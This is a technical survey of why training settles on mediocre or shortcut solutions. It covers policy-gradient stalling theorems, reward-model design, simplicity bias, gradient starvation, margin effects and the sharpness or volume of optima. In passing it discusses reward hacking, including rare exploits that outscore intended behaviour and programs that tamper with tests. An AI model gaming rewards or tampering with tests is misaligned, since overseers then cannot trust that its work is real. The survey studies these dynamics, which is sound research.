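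Convergence can be much slower on long tasks. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs multi-step problems in which the number of gradient updates needed is at least roughly the number of states raised to a power, and that power grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), a measure of how far ahead rewards matter. This happens even with exact gradients, a favourable starting policy and starting states that make exploration easy. These problems are a worst case, and typical tasks may be far easier.

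### A theorem about arbitrarily long delays

The earlier results did not show how strongly a policy would come to concentrate on a mediocre output. Shuning Shang and colleagues answered this question in April 2026 with the stalling theorem in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*.

The theorem assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Each output has a feature vector, a list of numbers that combines with the parameters to give its logit. These vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so one output's logit can change without affecting the others, as in a tabular policy. There is one best output, one mediocre output with a reward above zero, and a group of bad outputs that share a single reward of zero or less.

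The theorem compares two training runs from the same start. In one run the rewards are correct. In the other, the mediocre output wrongly receives the same low reward as the bad ones. Let p be the best output's starting probability, and let ε be a tolerance smaller than the gap in reward between the best and mediocre outputs. The time needed to come within ε of the maximum true reward is

- at least a constant times p^(−14/13) with the correct rewards;
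- at most a constant times p^(−1) with the mediocre output marked down.

As p approaches zero, the gap between these times grows without limit. Policy gradient can therefore learn the right behaviour faster from a wrong reward than from the correct one.

With the correct rewards, the mediocre output's logit grows faster than the best one's. The proof shows that the best output's probability keeps falling at least until all outputs other than the mediocre one have a combined probability of order p^(14/13) or less. The gradient is then so small that moving away from the mediocre output takes time of order p^(−14/13). If the mediocre output's reward is marked down, only the best output ever has a positive advantage, so its probability rises from the start. In the 901-output example, this lets the best output reach a probability of 90% after about 510 units of time, instead of more than 10⁸⁰⁰.

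The theorem guarantees a much shorter delay than "arbitrarily long" suggests. The ratio of the two bounds grows only as p^(−1/13), so making the best output a thousand times rarer raises the ratio by a factor of about 1.7. Because of the constants in the bounds, with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the lower bound exceeds the upper bound only when p is below about 10⁻⁷⁸.

The theorem's starting conditions are also narrow. With those rewards, the bad outputs must have a combined probability between 4% and 8%, and the best output must start below about one in a million, so the mediocre output starts at 92% or more. The theorem shows that a policy already close to a mediocre output can move even closer to it, but it doesn't cover the 901-output example, where the mediocre output starts at 10%.

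Shang and colleagues partly filled this gap with simulations that used the same three reward levels and varied how rare the best output was at the start. With the correct rewards, the policy first concentrated on the mediocre output and stagnated. When they lowered the mediocre output's reward, the policy moved directly to the best output. The difference was larger when the best output was rarer at the start. They saw similar trends when they estimated gradients from samples.

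A corollary links the theorem more closely to the geometric explanation. Suppose the proxy reward gives a middling score to an output the designers consider bad, but still scores the intended output highest. Training can then stall at the bad output for the same reasons, and this stall is an example of case C. The bad output only needs to score above the starting average and start out much more likely than the intended output.

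The calculation is the same whichever output the designers want. If the intended output is common and an exploit earns more reward but is rare, policy gradient can stall at the intended output, so hacking can start late even when the exploit scores highest. In a related result, Shang and colleagues prove that if two reward functions differ only on sufficiently rare outputs, training on either one for a given length of time produces nearly the same policy. But the rarity the proof requires grows exponentially with the length of training, so it gives little assurance about long runs.

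### Flat landscapes and reward variance

A policy can also learn slowly because its outputs all earn about the same reward. The variance of the reward is Σ π(y)(R(y) − J)², the average squared advantage. For a tabular policy, the squared length of the gradient is Σ π(y)²(R(y) − J)². No probability exceeds 1, so π(y)² is never larger than π(y), and therefore

(length of gradient)² ≤ variance of reward.

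If the variance is close to zero, the landscape is nearly flat in every direction, however much better some rare output may be.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), Noam Razin and colleagues studied reward models, which are networks that score a language model's responses, usually after training on human preferences. They showed that training is slow when the reward varies little across the starting policy's responses. A reward model could rank every pair of responses correctly and still lead to slow training if it gave the policy's usual responses almost identical scores.

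A run can stall at a mediocre output even if its variance starts high. In the 901-output example, the variance starts at 0.295 with the correct rewards and at only 0.004 with the mediocre output marked down. The run with the correct rewards stalls, although its starting variance is about 74 times as high. Its variance collapses during training, to about 0.03 when the mediocre output reaches 99% probability and 0.0003 when it reaches 99.99%. Shang and colleagues make the same point about their theorem. Measuring variance before training would therefore not have revealed the problem.

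They also tested whether their analysis helps predict which reward models work well, by training four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with 13 reward models. The usual way to judge a reward model is to count how often it ranks a worse response above a better one. Their modified count ignores such errors when all the worse responses score below the policy's average, since policy gradient tends to suppress those responses anyway. The modified count usually predicted the gains from training better than the standard one, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. Weighting the errors by how likely the responses were did not consistently help. The analysis therefore leaves most of what makes a reward model effective unexplained.

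### When outputs share features

In a neural network, raising one output's logit changes others too. Shang and colleagues describe this with feature vectors φ(y) that need not be at right angles. The logit of y then grows at the rate

π(y)A(y)‖φ(y)‖² + Σ π(z)A(z)⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩,

where A is the advantage, ‖φ(y)‖ is the length of the vector and the sum runs over all other outputs. The inner product ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩ is positive when two vectors point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposing ones. An output with positive advantage pulls similar outputs up and pushes opposing outputs down.

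Even a slight similarity between the best and mediocre outputs can have a large effect, because the mediocre output's contribution is so large. Suppose that all the vectors in the 901-output example have length 1 and only those two outputs overlap. An inner product of 0.1 makes the best output's logit grow about ten times as fast, so its probability rises at the start instead of falling. This reversal happens at an inner product of about 0.09. With an inner product of −0.1, the best output's probability falls by about 3% per unit, compared with 1.4% when there is no overlap.

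Strongly opposed features can turn the plateau into a trap. Suppose a policy has a single parameter x, and its logits are x for a mediocre output with reward 0.8, −x for the best output with reward 1, and 0 for a bad output with reward −1. The expected reward has a minimum at about x = 0.16, where the mediocre output has a probability of 39% and the best one 28%. If x starts above this point, gradient ascent increases it forever and the reward approaches 0.8, whereas if x starts below it, the reward approaches 1. As in the two-peak landscape, longer training does not help a run that starts on the wrong side.

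When the mediocre and best outputs have very similar features, the opposite happens, and learning the mediocre output also makes the best one more likely. Shang and colleagues find that a middling reward for the mediocre output may even be necessary for training to reach the best one. A proxy can therefore block the intended behaviour or serve as a step towards it, depending on how similar their features are inside the network. A half-finished proof may require most of the same skills as a complete one, while a program that tampers with the tests may share much less with one that solves the problem. The theorem does not provide a way to measure this similarity in a large model.

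### Half credit for half the task

An experiment with partial credit tests these ideas in a language model. Shang and colleagues added the same two instructions to every ordinary prompt in each dataset. One such instruction required the response to start with a verb. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with GRPO under two reward schemes. One gave 0.5 for each instruction the response followed. The other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

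When the model started out much more likely to follow one instruction than the other, giving half credit for following just one could lead it to learn only the easier instruction. The all-or-nothing reward, which gave credit only for following both, led the model to learn both. When the model was about equally likely to follow either instruction at the start, both rewards tended to work well.

The failure with half credit is an example of case C. A model that follows only the easier instruction earns about 0.5, and a model that follows both would earn 1 under the same scheme. The all-or-nothing run shows that training from the same starting point can produce a model that follows both.

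There were exceptions. In some cases the two instructions had very different starting probabilities, but the model learned both quickly with half credit, even where the all-or-nothing reward failed. A simple calculation suggests why this might happen. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of following the easier and the harder instruction, and suppose that a separate logit controls each. The slope of the expected reward along the harder instruction's logit is then

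- ½q₂(1 − q₂) with half credit;
- q₁q₂(1 − q₂) with the all-or-nothing reward.

Half credit always reinforces following the harder instruction, and it gives the stronger signal whenever q₁ is below one half. A lasting stall therefore requires the two instructions to compete, as when following one makes the other harder to follow. Starting probabilities alone do not predict where such a stall will occur.

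All-or-nothing rewards also fail when success is too rare to sample. Shang and colleagues cite other work from 2026 in which the starting model almost never produced a fully correct answer. Training went better when it began with partial rewards and later switched to all-or-nothing rewards than when it used all-or-nothing rewards throughout.

### Changing the algorithm to leave the corner

Natural policy gradient climbs the same reward landscape but removes the trap when gradients are exact and the policy is tabular, so the landscape alone does not cause the trap. The method rescales the gradient according to how much each parameter affects the policy's probabilities. In the tabular case, this cancels the factor π(y), so each logit grows at a rate equal to its advantage. In the 901-output example, the best logit then gains on the mediocre one by 0.2 per unit, and the two outputs become equally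 likely after about 23 units. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the number of steps this method needs does not depend on the number of outputs or states. However, it requires the advantage of every output, and an algorithm that learns from samples has no information about an output it has never produced.

With the standard policy gradient update, sampling noise is unlikely to move a policy out of a corner, the region where one output has almost all the probability. Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2022), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, point out that the average update and its random variation both shrink towards zero near a corner. Almost every sample there is the dominant output, and the standard update raises that output's logit in proportion to 1 − π, where π is its probability, so the change is nearly zero. Their alternative estimator has the same average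 but continues to vary near the corner when rewards are noisy, so the policy moves at random until it begins to try other outputs.

Another approach, entropy regularisation, adds a bonus of strength τ for spreading probability over many outputs. Mei and colleagues prove that training then converges exponentially fast, but to a policy that gives each output a probability proportional to exp(R(y)/τ). In the 901-output example, the best output gets 88% of the probability when τ = 0.1. When τ = 0.5 it gets less than 6%, because the bonus for spreading probability over the 899 bad outputs outweighs their low reward. Lowering τ reduces this distortion but makes the bonus less helpful.

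Another option is to replace the softmax function with the escort transform, which Mei and colleagues propose. It makes each probability proportional to a power of its parameter's absolute value. With a power of 2, the update depends on the square root of an output's probability, and in the example the mediocre output initially grows about 9 times as fast as the best one, instead of 89 times. In the four-room world, this version quickly reached the goal with a reward of 1.0.

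*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, May 2026) analyses a method that keeps the softmax but changes the weight of each update. Mei and Osband trace the trap to how ordinary policy gradient penalises bad outputs. Penalising an output lowers its logit and raises the others in proportion to their probabilities, so near a corner, where one output has almost all the probability, that dominant output gets almost all of the increase. Outputs that beat the dominant one help the best output catch up, or at least do not hinder it.

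Their method, Delightful Policy Gradient, multiplies each output's contribution to the update by a number between 0 and 1:

w(y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−A(y)ℓ(y)/η)), with ℓ(y) = −log π(y).

Here ℓ measures how surprising the output is and η is a temperature setting. With η = 1, an output with a probability of one in 100,000 keeps about 91% of its weight if it is slightly good (an advantage of 0.2), but only about a billionth if it is very bad (an advantage of −1.8). Rare successes therefore still count, while penalties for rare failures no longer strengthen the dominant output.

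In the limit where η approaches zero, the method ignores every output with a negative advantage. For this version, Mei and Osband prove that the time to leave the neighbourhood of a corner, or for the best output to draw level with the dominant one, is at most

(4K/(Δε)) × log(π(dominant)/π(best)),

where K is the number of outputs, Δ is the best output's lead in reward over the dominant one and ε is the starting probability of everything except the dominant output. The proof requires the policy to start close to the corner and the best output to have at least a 1/K share of ε. The bound still becomes large when ε is tiny, so this is not instant escape from a deep corner.

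In their test with three outputs, the best output started with less than a fifth of the remaining probability, although the proof requires a third. The method still escaped quickly. As the reward gap between the top two outputs narrowed from 0.5 to 0.01, the method's escape time grew roughly in proportion to one over the gap, while ordinary policy gradient's escape time grew faster.

They also trained a small neural network to label every image of a handwritten digit with the same wrong digit, for between one and 10,000 steps, and then rewarded it for correct answers for another 10,000 steps. Longer pretraining led to a higher final error with ordinary policy gradient, but made little difference with the delightful version. The theorem does not cover this case, because the network's parameters were shared across all images.

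When situations share parameters, ignoring negative advantages can also make policy gradient fail where the ordinary version succeeds. Mei and Osband give an example in which an agent faces one of two situations with equal probability, and a single parameter sets the probability p of taking a certain action in both. The action earns 10 in one situation and −100 in the other, and not taking it earns nothing. The average reward is −45p, so the best choice is p = 0, and ordinary policy gradient moves towards it. The version that ignores negative advantages settles at p = 1/11, where it loses about 4 points per attempt on average.

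## Why networks learn simple cues before intended ones

In supervised learning, every update uses the correct answer, even if the network was unlikely to give it. Networks trained this way still learn shortcuts, so the correct answer's low starting probability cannot be the only reason networks learn proxies.

Networks tend to learn an easy cue before the intended one, and they often fail to learn the intended one even after much more training. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which differ in how much of this behavior they cover and in the remedy they suggest.

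| Account | Why one cue comes first | Why the other may never follow | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity bias | It needs a simpler rule | No reason given | Removing the simple cue |
| Gradient starvation | It is stronger or more frequent | Examples already classified send almost no gradient | Limiting the network's confidence |
| Availability | It is easier to extract from the input | No reason given | Making the easy cue smaller or fainter |
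| Margin bias | Its values are larger | It gives the same confidence with smaller weights | Aiming for equal confidence on every example |

More than one of these accounts may be true of the same network.

### One cut or several

It is hard to say which of two features in a photograph is simpler, so Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which they knew which features were simpler. (This is a different team from the one that studied goal misgeneralization.) In one dataset, each example is a list of 50 numbers and belongs to one of two classes. The first number lies between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so a single threshold at zero separates them. Each of the other 49 numbers falls into one of five ranges that alternate between the classes, so a rule based on any of these numbers needs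 four thresholds. Each of the 50 numbers predicts the class perfectly on its own.

To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which breaks its connection with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the complex features at once changed neither their accuracy nor their confidence. This happened with several kinds of network, even when there were 249 complex features and only one simple one. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy from the same number of examples when the simple feature was missing.

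The result was the same with pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks classified the pictures by the digit alone, although one could reach 95.4% accuracy given only the photographs.

These experiments are examples of case B because the simple and complex rules tie or nearly tie on the training data. In another version, Shah and colleagues made the simple feature uninformative for 10% of the examples, so a rule based on it could be right only 95% of the time. The complex features, now with seven slabs each, still predicted the label perfectly. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored 94% to 95% on new examples. A search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings did not change this.

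That looks like case C, but the networks' accuracy on the training examples was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they must have memorised most of the examples whose labels the simple feature could not predict. The simple rule plus memorisation gave training accuracy almost as high as the complex rule, and a substantial gap between the two appeared only on new data.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer. After a fixed number of updates, the weights on a one-cut feature are larger than those on a three-slab feature by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs. The proof covers the beginning of training, so it explains why the network learns the simple feature first. It also depends on data with known features. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier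 demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They define the bias rigorously for networks with one hidden layer.

### The gradient from an example already classified

The usual loss for a two-class problem suggests why learning one feature can slow down another. Write the label y as +1 or −1 and the network's output as f. The margin m = yf is positive when the network is right, and it grows with the network's confidence. The logistic loss for one example is

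log(1 + e^(−m)),

and its slope with respect to m has size 1/(1 + e^m). This number is the weight of the example in the gradient. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, about 0.018 at a margin of 4 and about 0.0003 at a margin of 8. It also equals one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label, the same factor that shrinks the policy gradient update near a corner.

Suppose that a linear model has two features, a shortcut with the value 10y and an intended feature with the value y. Its output is f = w₁(10y) + w₂y, so the margin is 10w₁ + w₂. Both weights start at zero, and they grow at the rates

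10/(1 + e^m) for w₁, and 1/(1 + e^m) for w₂.

If the intended feature were the only one, the margin would reach 4 after about 58 units of time. With the shortcut present, it reaches 4 after 0.57 units, and the shortcut supplies 3.96 of the 4. Both weights then grow slowly. After 58 units, w₂ is about 0.086, rather than the 4 it would have reached without the shortcut. The gradient never becomes zero, but w₂ would take about 10¹⁷³ units to reach 4, which is longer than any actual training run could last.

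*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and described it for features that differ in frequency, where the most common features starve the gradient for rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) defined it more broadly, saying that one feature starves another if strengthening the first in the data lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens when two features of unequal strength overlap slightly across the examples, assuming a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its parameters.

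Pezeshki and colleagues also showed that a small change in the data can cause gradient starvation. They trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, leaving a gap of 0.1 that a straight line could pass through. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training did not restore the curve, and neither did a different optimiser, a different architecture or several standard methods against overfitting. A penalty on large outputs, which they call spectral decoupling, did restore it. The penalty stops the margins from growing so large that the gradient disappears.

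Starvation therefore explains both the order of learning and the failure to catch up, provided that the easy cue classifies nearly every example. It explains less well the results on the dataset where the simple feature was uninformative for 10% of the examples. An example misclassified with a margin of −4 has a gradient weight of 0.98, so the exceptions should have kept pushing the network towards the complex features.

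### Easy cues against reliable ones

The strength of a feature in the starvation theorem combines how reliably it indicates the label with how easily a network can extract it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call these properties predictivity and availability in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, and they varied them separately. In their data, a core feature indicated the correct label 90% of the time, and a shortcut feature did so at most as often. They mixed the two into an input of 100 numbers and made the shortcut more available by scaling up its contribution. Because both features carried information, even the best possible classifier would make some use of the shortcut, so the researchers measured how much more the networks relied on it than that classifier would.

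When the features were equally reliable, networks favoured the more available one. They also favoured a less reliable shortcut if it was sufficiently more available, such as one that was right 85% of the time and 64 times as large as the core feature. This bias was stronger in deeper networks. In a test with pictures of a circle and a square, a standard image network relied too heavily on the larger shape even when that shape's colour was the less reliable guide to the label.

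Hermann and colleagues derived a formula for the trade-off between a feature's availability and its accuracy in very wide networks with one hidden layer. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's availability and μ is the distance of each class average from zero, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. The network is therefore more sensitive to the less accurate feature if that feature is more than about 1.24 times as available. A feature that is right only 60% of the time would have to be about 5 times as available as the 90% feature. The derivation uses several approximations, so these thresholds are unlikely to be exact for real networks.

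The same trade-off appeared in photographs of birds against land or water. The bird indicated the label 99% of the time, but networks relied on the background more than its reliability justified. Making the bird larger, or removing patches or colour from the background, improved accuracy on images where the background pointed to the wrong label. The availability of the cues therefore helps predict which one a network will rely on, and changing it can change the result. But availability does not explain why further training fails to correct a preference for the less reliable cue.

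### Why the better feature stays unlearned

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also argue, in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, that simplicity bias describes early training but does not explain why a network fails to learn a more predictive feature later. Their main example is a linear model with two informative features, neither simpler than the other. The shortcut is +10 or −10 and agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples. The stable feature is +1 or −1 and always agrees with the label. The other 298 inputs are noise.

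The researchers trained the model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. A model that used only the stable feature would have classified every training and test example correctly. After 50,000 passes through the training data, the trained model still did worse than chance on the test. It classified every training example correctly and its training loss was around a billionth, so it was not stuck at a high loss.

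On new examples where the shortcut agreed with the label, the model was right about 90% of the time. Where they disagreed, it was right only about 30% of the time, although it had correctly classified all of the roughly 100 training examples of this kind. The model had learned the shortcut and then used the noise to memorise the exceptions.

The explanation comes from an earlier theorem about logistic loss. If some linear rule classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero by making the weights larger. As the weights grow, their proportions approach those of the max-margin classifier, the linear rule with the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

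A simplified calculation shows how relying on a shortcut can give a smaller sum of squared weights than relying on the stable feature. Using the stable feature alone requires a weight of 1 for a margin of 1, so the sum of squares is 1. The shortcut's values are ten times as large, so it needs a weight of 0.1, whose square is 0.01. This gives a margin of 1 where the shortcut agrees with the label and −1 where it disagrees. The model can raise the margin on each of these exceptions to 1 by putting small weights on that example's noise. The squares of an example's 298 noise values add up to about 298, so each exception adds 4/298, or about 0.013, to the sum of squared weights if the noise in different examples does not overlap. With 20 exceptions, the total is about 0.28. The best mixture of the two strategies lowers it to about 0.22, with the shortcut supplying 78% of the margin on the examples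 where it agrees with the label.

In this simplified version, memorising 100 exceptions would be less efficient than using the stable feature. The actual model still relied more on the shortcut with about that many exceptions, so the calculation illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict how many exceptions would stop it. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature when there are few enough exceptions, enough noise inputs and a large enough difference in scale. This can happen even when the model has fewer parameters than training examples.

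The margin account explains why this linear model never comes to rely mainly on the better feature. More training brings the model closer to the max-margin classifier, which relies on the shortcut. Both rules can bring the training loss arbitrarily close to zero, but gradient descent favours the shortcut because it needs smaller weights. The result therefore does not fit the description of a search stuck at an inferior local optimum.

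The account also suggests a remedy, which is to encourage equal margins across examples. When a linear model has fewer inputs than training examples, as in this task, the only rule that gives every example the same positive margin is the one that uses the stable feature alone. Puli and colleagues tested four losses that discourage margins from growing beyond a moderate size. On the bird photographs, accuracy in the worst-affected group rose from 70.8% with the standard loss to between 75.9% and 80.5%. Results improved similarly in classifying hair colour and toxic comments, though each figure is an average of only two runs. Changing the learning rate and weight decay with the standard loss could also move accuracy on the hair-colour task by more than 20 points, so the bias depends partly on ordinary training settings.

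One of the four losses is spectral decoupling, the penalty that Pezeshki and colleagues introduced to prevent starvation. Puli and colleagues note that the penalty works in their linear example even though an assumption behind the starvation theory fails there, so its success elsewhere is compatible with either account.

Hermann and colleagues found that linear models were relatively unbiased, which seems to contradict this example. The difference probably comes from the data. In Hermann and colleagues' dataset, the classes overlap, so no linear rule is perfect and the weights settle at finite values. Multiplying a feature by ten then makes its best weight ten times smaller. Puli and colleagues' dataset allows a perfect rule, so the weights can keep growing, and the scale of each feature affects their final proportions. That dataset also contains noise that the model can use to memorise exceptions.

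### Small leads that compound

Simplicity bias may also last longer than Puli and colleagues suggest. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer whose weights start very small. Early in training, each hidden unit's weights grow exponentially, at a rate that depends on the input pattern the unit responds to. If two units start with weights of one millionth and grow at rates of 1 and 0.8, the slower one has reached only 0.01 by the time the faster one reaches 0.1. Smaller starting weights make this lead larger.

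Tsoy and Konstantinov proved that a few patterns come to dominate the network in this way, and that these patterns do not depend on how many hidden units it has. They also studied data whose label depends on whether two features agree, so no straight line separates the classes. On this data, the bias grew stronger late in training, as the loss approached zero. This part of the proof relies on an assumption about a four-unit network, which they checked by experiment. Tests on combined digits and photographs supported their suggestion that features from the middle of training adapt better to new tasks than those from the end.

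Gradient descent may not be the only source of the bias. Teney and colleagues found that networks with random, untrained weights already favoured simple functions. Scimeca and colleagues attributed the preference to the large share of parameter space that simple cues occupy (both summarised in Lai and Jin, 2025, *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks*).

### Coarse shading and fine texture

Shah and colleagues used artificial data to show that a simple cue could lower accuracy on new examples of the same kind. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss with real images. They studied tasks in which fine patterns matter more than an object's outline, such as classifying tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. A mathematical transformation can split an image into low-frequency components, which vary gradually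 across the image as shading does, and high-frequency components, which contain the fine detail.

Networks trained on the full images based most of their decisions on a few low-frequency components. Artificial fog, which mainly disturbs these components, lowered accuracy by up to 70% on some tasks, whereas blurring the fine detail had little effect. The researchers then removed the lowest frequencies from both the training and the test images and trained networks from scratch. Accuracy on ordinary images rose by up to 10%, and accuracy in fog by up to 40%. The results were similar across several architectures, optimisers and training settings.

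The gain in accuracy is more informative than the greater reliance on fine detail, which was bound to follow once the coarse components were gone. Removing components can only take away information, so some rule for the full images must have been at least as good as the one learned from the filtered images, and training did not find it. In terms of accuracy on new images, this is the kind of failure that the geometric explanation describes. But the experiment does not show that the better rule would also have scored higher on the training images, where memorisation could have closed the gap. It also does not decide between the accounts, since coarse shading is plausibly simpler, more available and larger in scale than fine texture.

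Pretraining on large datasets does not always prevent reliance on shortcuts. Şirin and colleagues added a simple classifier to several large pretrained models, including some built for tissue images, and found that these models could also rely on low-frequency shortcuts. Some overcame these shortcuts, but the large models could still be much less accurate than a small network trained from scratch on the pruned images.

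### When the simple cue is the intended one

If networks favour simple cues, they should do well when the intended cue is simple and the distracting one is complicated. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, tested this case and the reverse by joining digits to photographs and changing which of the two determined the label.

When the photograph determined the label, the four possible labels were car, truck, cat and dog. During training, each digit appeared with only some of these classes. The digit 1, for example, always appeared with a car or a cat. The network could have ignored the digits, but it relied on them. When Du tested it on new pictures that combined digits and photographs freely, it labelled 99.7% of the pictures with a 1 as cars or cats. It labelled 99% of the dogs that appeared with a 1 as cats. Its overall accuracy was 49%, compared with 88% for a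 network trained on the photographs alone.

The network had learned something from the photographs, because it told vehicles from animals correctly 97% of the time. It needed only that distinction once the digit had narrowed the choice to a car or a cat. Starvation would predict this, since the gradient fades only for distinctions the network has already made. Retraining the network's last layer on freely combined pictures raised its accuracy to 68%, so the network still contained some information about the unused distinctions, but apparently not all of it.

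Du then made the digit determine the label and let the photographs narrow down the possible digits. The network could have used the photographs as a partial guide, as it had used the digits before, but it did not, and it scored 99% on pictures that combined digits and photographs freely. The bias toward simple cues therefore helped when the simple cue was the intended one.

The network did not always favour digits, however. Du also paired them with a still simpler cue, a white patch in one corner of a black image. Accuracy fell to 50% when the digit was the intended cue and the patch a partial guide, but was 100% when the patch was the intended cue. The network therefore learned to rely on digits alone when the alternative was a photograph, but not when it was a patch. The bias depends on how simple the intended cue is relative to the alternatives, so a network may still fail to learn an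 intended behaviour that seems simple in isolation if something simpler is available.

The bias can also be harmless or useful. Şirin and colleagues also tested networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, where overall shape is a good guide to the class. The networks got most of their accuracy from the lower frequencies, but removing the lowest ones improved accuracy by only 0.6%, compared with up to 10% for the texture tasks. Pezeshki and colleagues note that starvation can protect a network from overfitting when the dominant feature is the same in training and in use, because it keeps the network from learning weaker features that hold only in the training data.

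## What it means for an optimum to be narrow

In the geometric explanation, a network might rely on digits rather than photographs because rules based on digits fill more of its parameter space. The digit rule would then be a broad optimum and the photograph rule a narrow one. But "narrow" can refer to several properties. An optimum may have high curvature, so that the score falls quickly as the parameters move away from it. It may have a small volume, meaning that few parameter settings produce the behaviour. Some people also call a behaviour narrow if the starting policy rarely produces it. This property is separate from the optimum's shape, since in the 901-output example the best and mediocre outputs had very different starting probabilities but optima of exactly the same shape.

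### Curvature can change while the function stays the same

Most work on curvature comes from supervised learning, so it concerns minima of a loss rather than peaks of reward. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that the curvature of the loss around a network's parameters can change enormously without changing what the network computes.

A network with two weights is enough to demonstrate this. Let its output for an input x be

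y = a · max(0, bx).

If b is positive, multiplying b by 10 and dividing a by 10 leaves the output the same for every x. Suppose the network should output 1 when x = 1, and the loss is ½(ab − 1)². Every pair of positive weights with ab = 1 then gives zero loss, and all these pairs compute the same function. At these solutions, the curvature of the loss in the steepest direction is a² + b², which is 2 when a = b = 1 and about 100 when a = 0.1 and b = 10. Raising a by 0.01 increases the loss by 0.00005 at the flatter solution and by 0.005 at the sharper one.

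Dinh and colleagues prove that the same trick works in larger networks whose units apply the function max(0, x). Any minimum with some curvature has an equivalent minimum with arbitrarily high curvature, and in deep networks many directions can become sharp at once. Measuring the largest rise in loss within a fixed distance has the same problem. They could not show this problem for a version of the measure that tests only a random subset of directions. But if the network stores each weight vector as a length and a direction, as some networks do, rescaling can make the value of that version arbitrarily small.

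Curvature still affects training, because gradient descent acts on the actual parameters. It overshoots and moves away from any minimum where the curvature exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.03, the limit is about 67. In the two-weight network, a run that starts at a = 0.11 and b = 10 overshoots by growing amounts for several steps, then settles near a = 0.4 and b = 2.5, where the curvature is about 6. The final network computes the same function as the sharp minimum near the starting point, so high curvature in one trained network does not show that its behaviour is hard to reach. A claim that a reward hack is sharp, for example, needs to specify the measure of sharpness and the parameters it applies to.

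Flatness is also not a reliable sign that a network has learned the intended rule. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied two-layer networks in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*. In some settings, flatness provably leads to good performance on new data, but in others some of the flattest networks perform badly, and algorithms that seek flat minima may or may not avoid them. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that both sharp and flat networks can generalise perfectly on artificial tasks.

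### How much of parameter space a rule occupies

In online discussions of AI alignment, the usual case for narrowness is the volume argument, that a rule which fixes more parameters occupies less of the parameter space. Suppose a network had 100 parameters that could each be 0 or 1. A rule that fixed 10 of them would leave 2⁹⁰ possible settings, and a rule that fixed 20 would leave 2⁸⁰, about a thousandth as many. One reply is that broad regions may contain large collections of rough heuristics that happen to fit the training data equally well, rather than simple rules.

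Volume is harder to define for real parameters because they are continuous. In the two-weight network, the settings with ab between 0.9 and 1.1 form an endless strip, whose area grows by about 0.46 with each tenfold increase in b. Dinh and colleagues prove that every minimum of such a network, except those with a layer of zero weights, lies in a region of infinite volume where the loss is almost constant. Comparing volumes therefore requires a limit on the parameters or a weighting over them. A natural weighting is the distribution from which engineers draw the starting weights, because volume then means the probability that a random draw produces the behaviour.

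Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, looked for differences in volume between cues. They trained networks on images of simple shapes in which colour, size, shape and orientation all changed together, so any one cue identified the class perfectly. They then tested the networks on images that combined the cues freely, to see which ones each network used. A plain feedforward network, a convolutional network and a transformer all relied mainly on colour. The ranking of the cues was stable across ten runs from different starting weights. On photographs of faces, the networks favoured ethnicity, then gender, then age.

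To study rules that training rarely chose, the researchers trained further convolutional networks on images in which only one cue predicted the label. A network that had learned orientation in this way also classified the original training images correctly, so they could compare it with a colour network on the same loss. They did so in several ways:

- They plotted the loss along random directions. It was flatter and wider around colour networks than around orientation networks.
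- They shifted a network's parameters by a random amount and retrained it on the original images. Colour networks returned to colour even after large shifts, while the others gradually changed to colour. By the size of shift they tolerated, the cues ranked as colour, shape, size and orientation.
- They found curved paths of near-zero loss from one network to another. On the path from colour to orientation, the networks kept using colour until close to the orientation end.

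They also estimated each cue's complexity by finding the smallest convolutional network that could learn it with less than 1% training error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even a network with 273,000 parameters did not reach that error on orientation. When all four cues were available, the convolutional network relied on them in the same order, most on colour and least on orientation.

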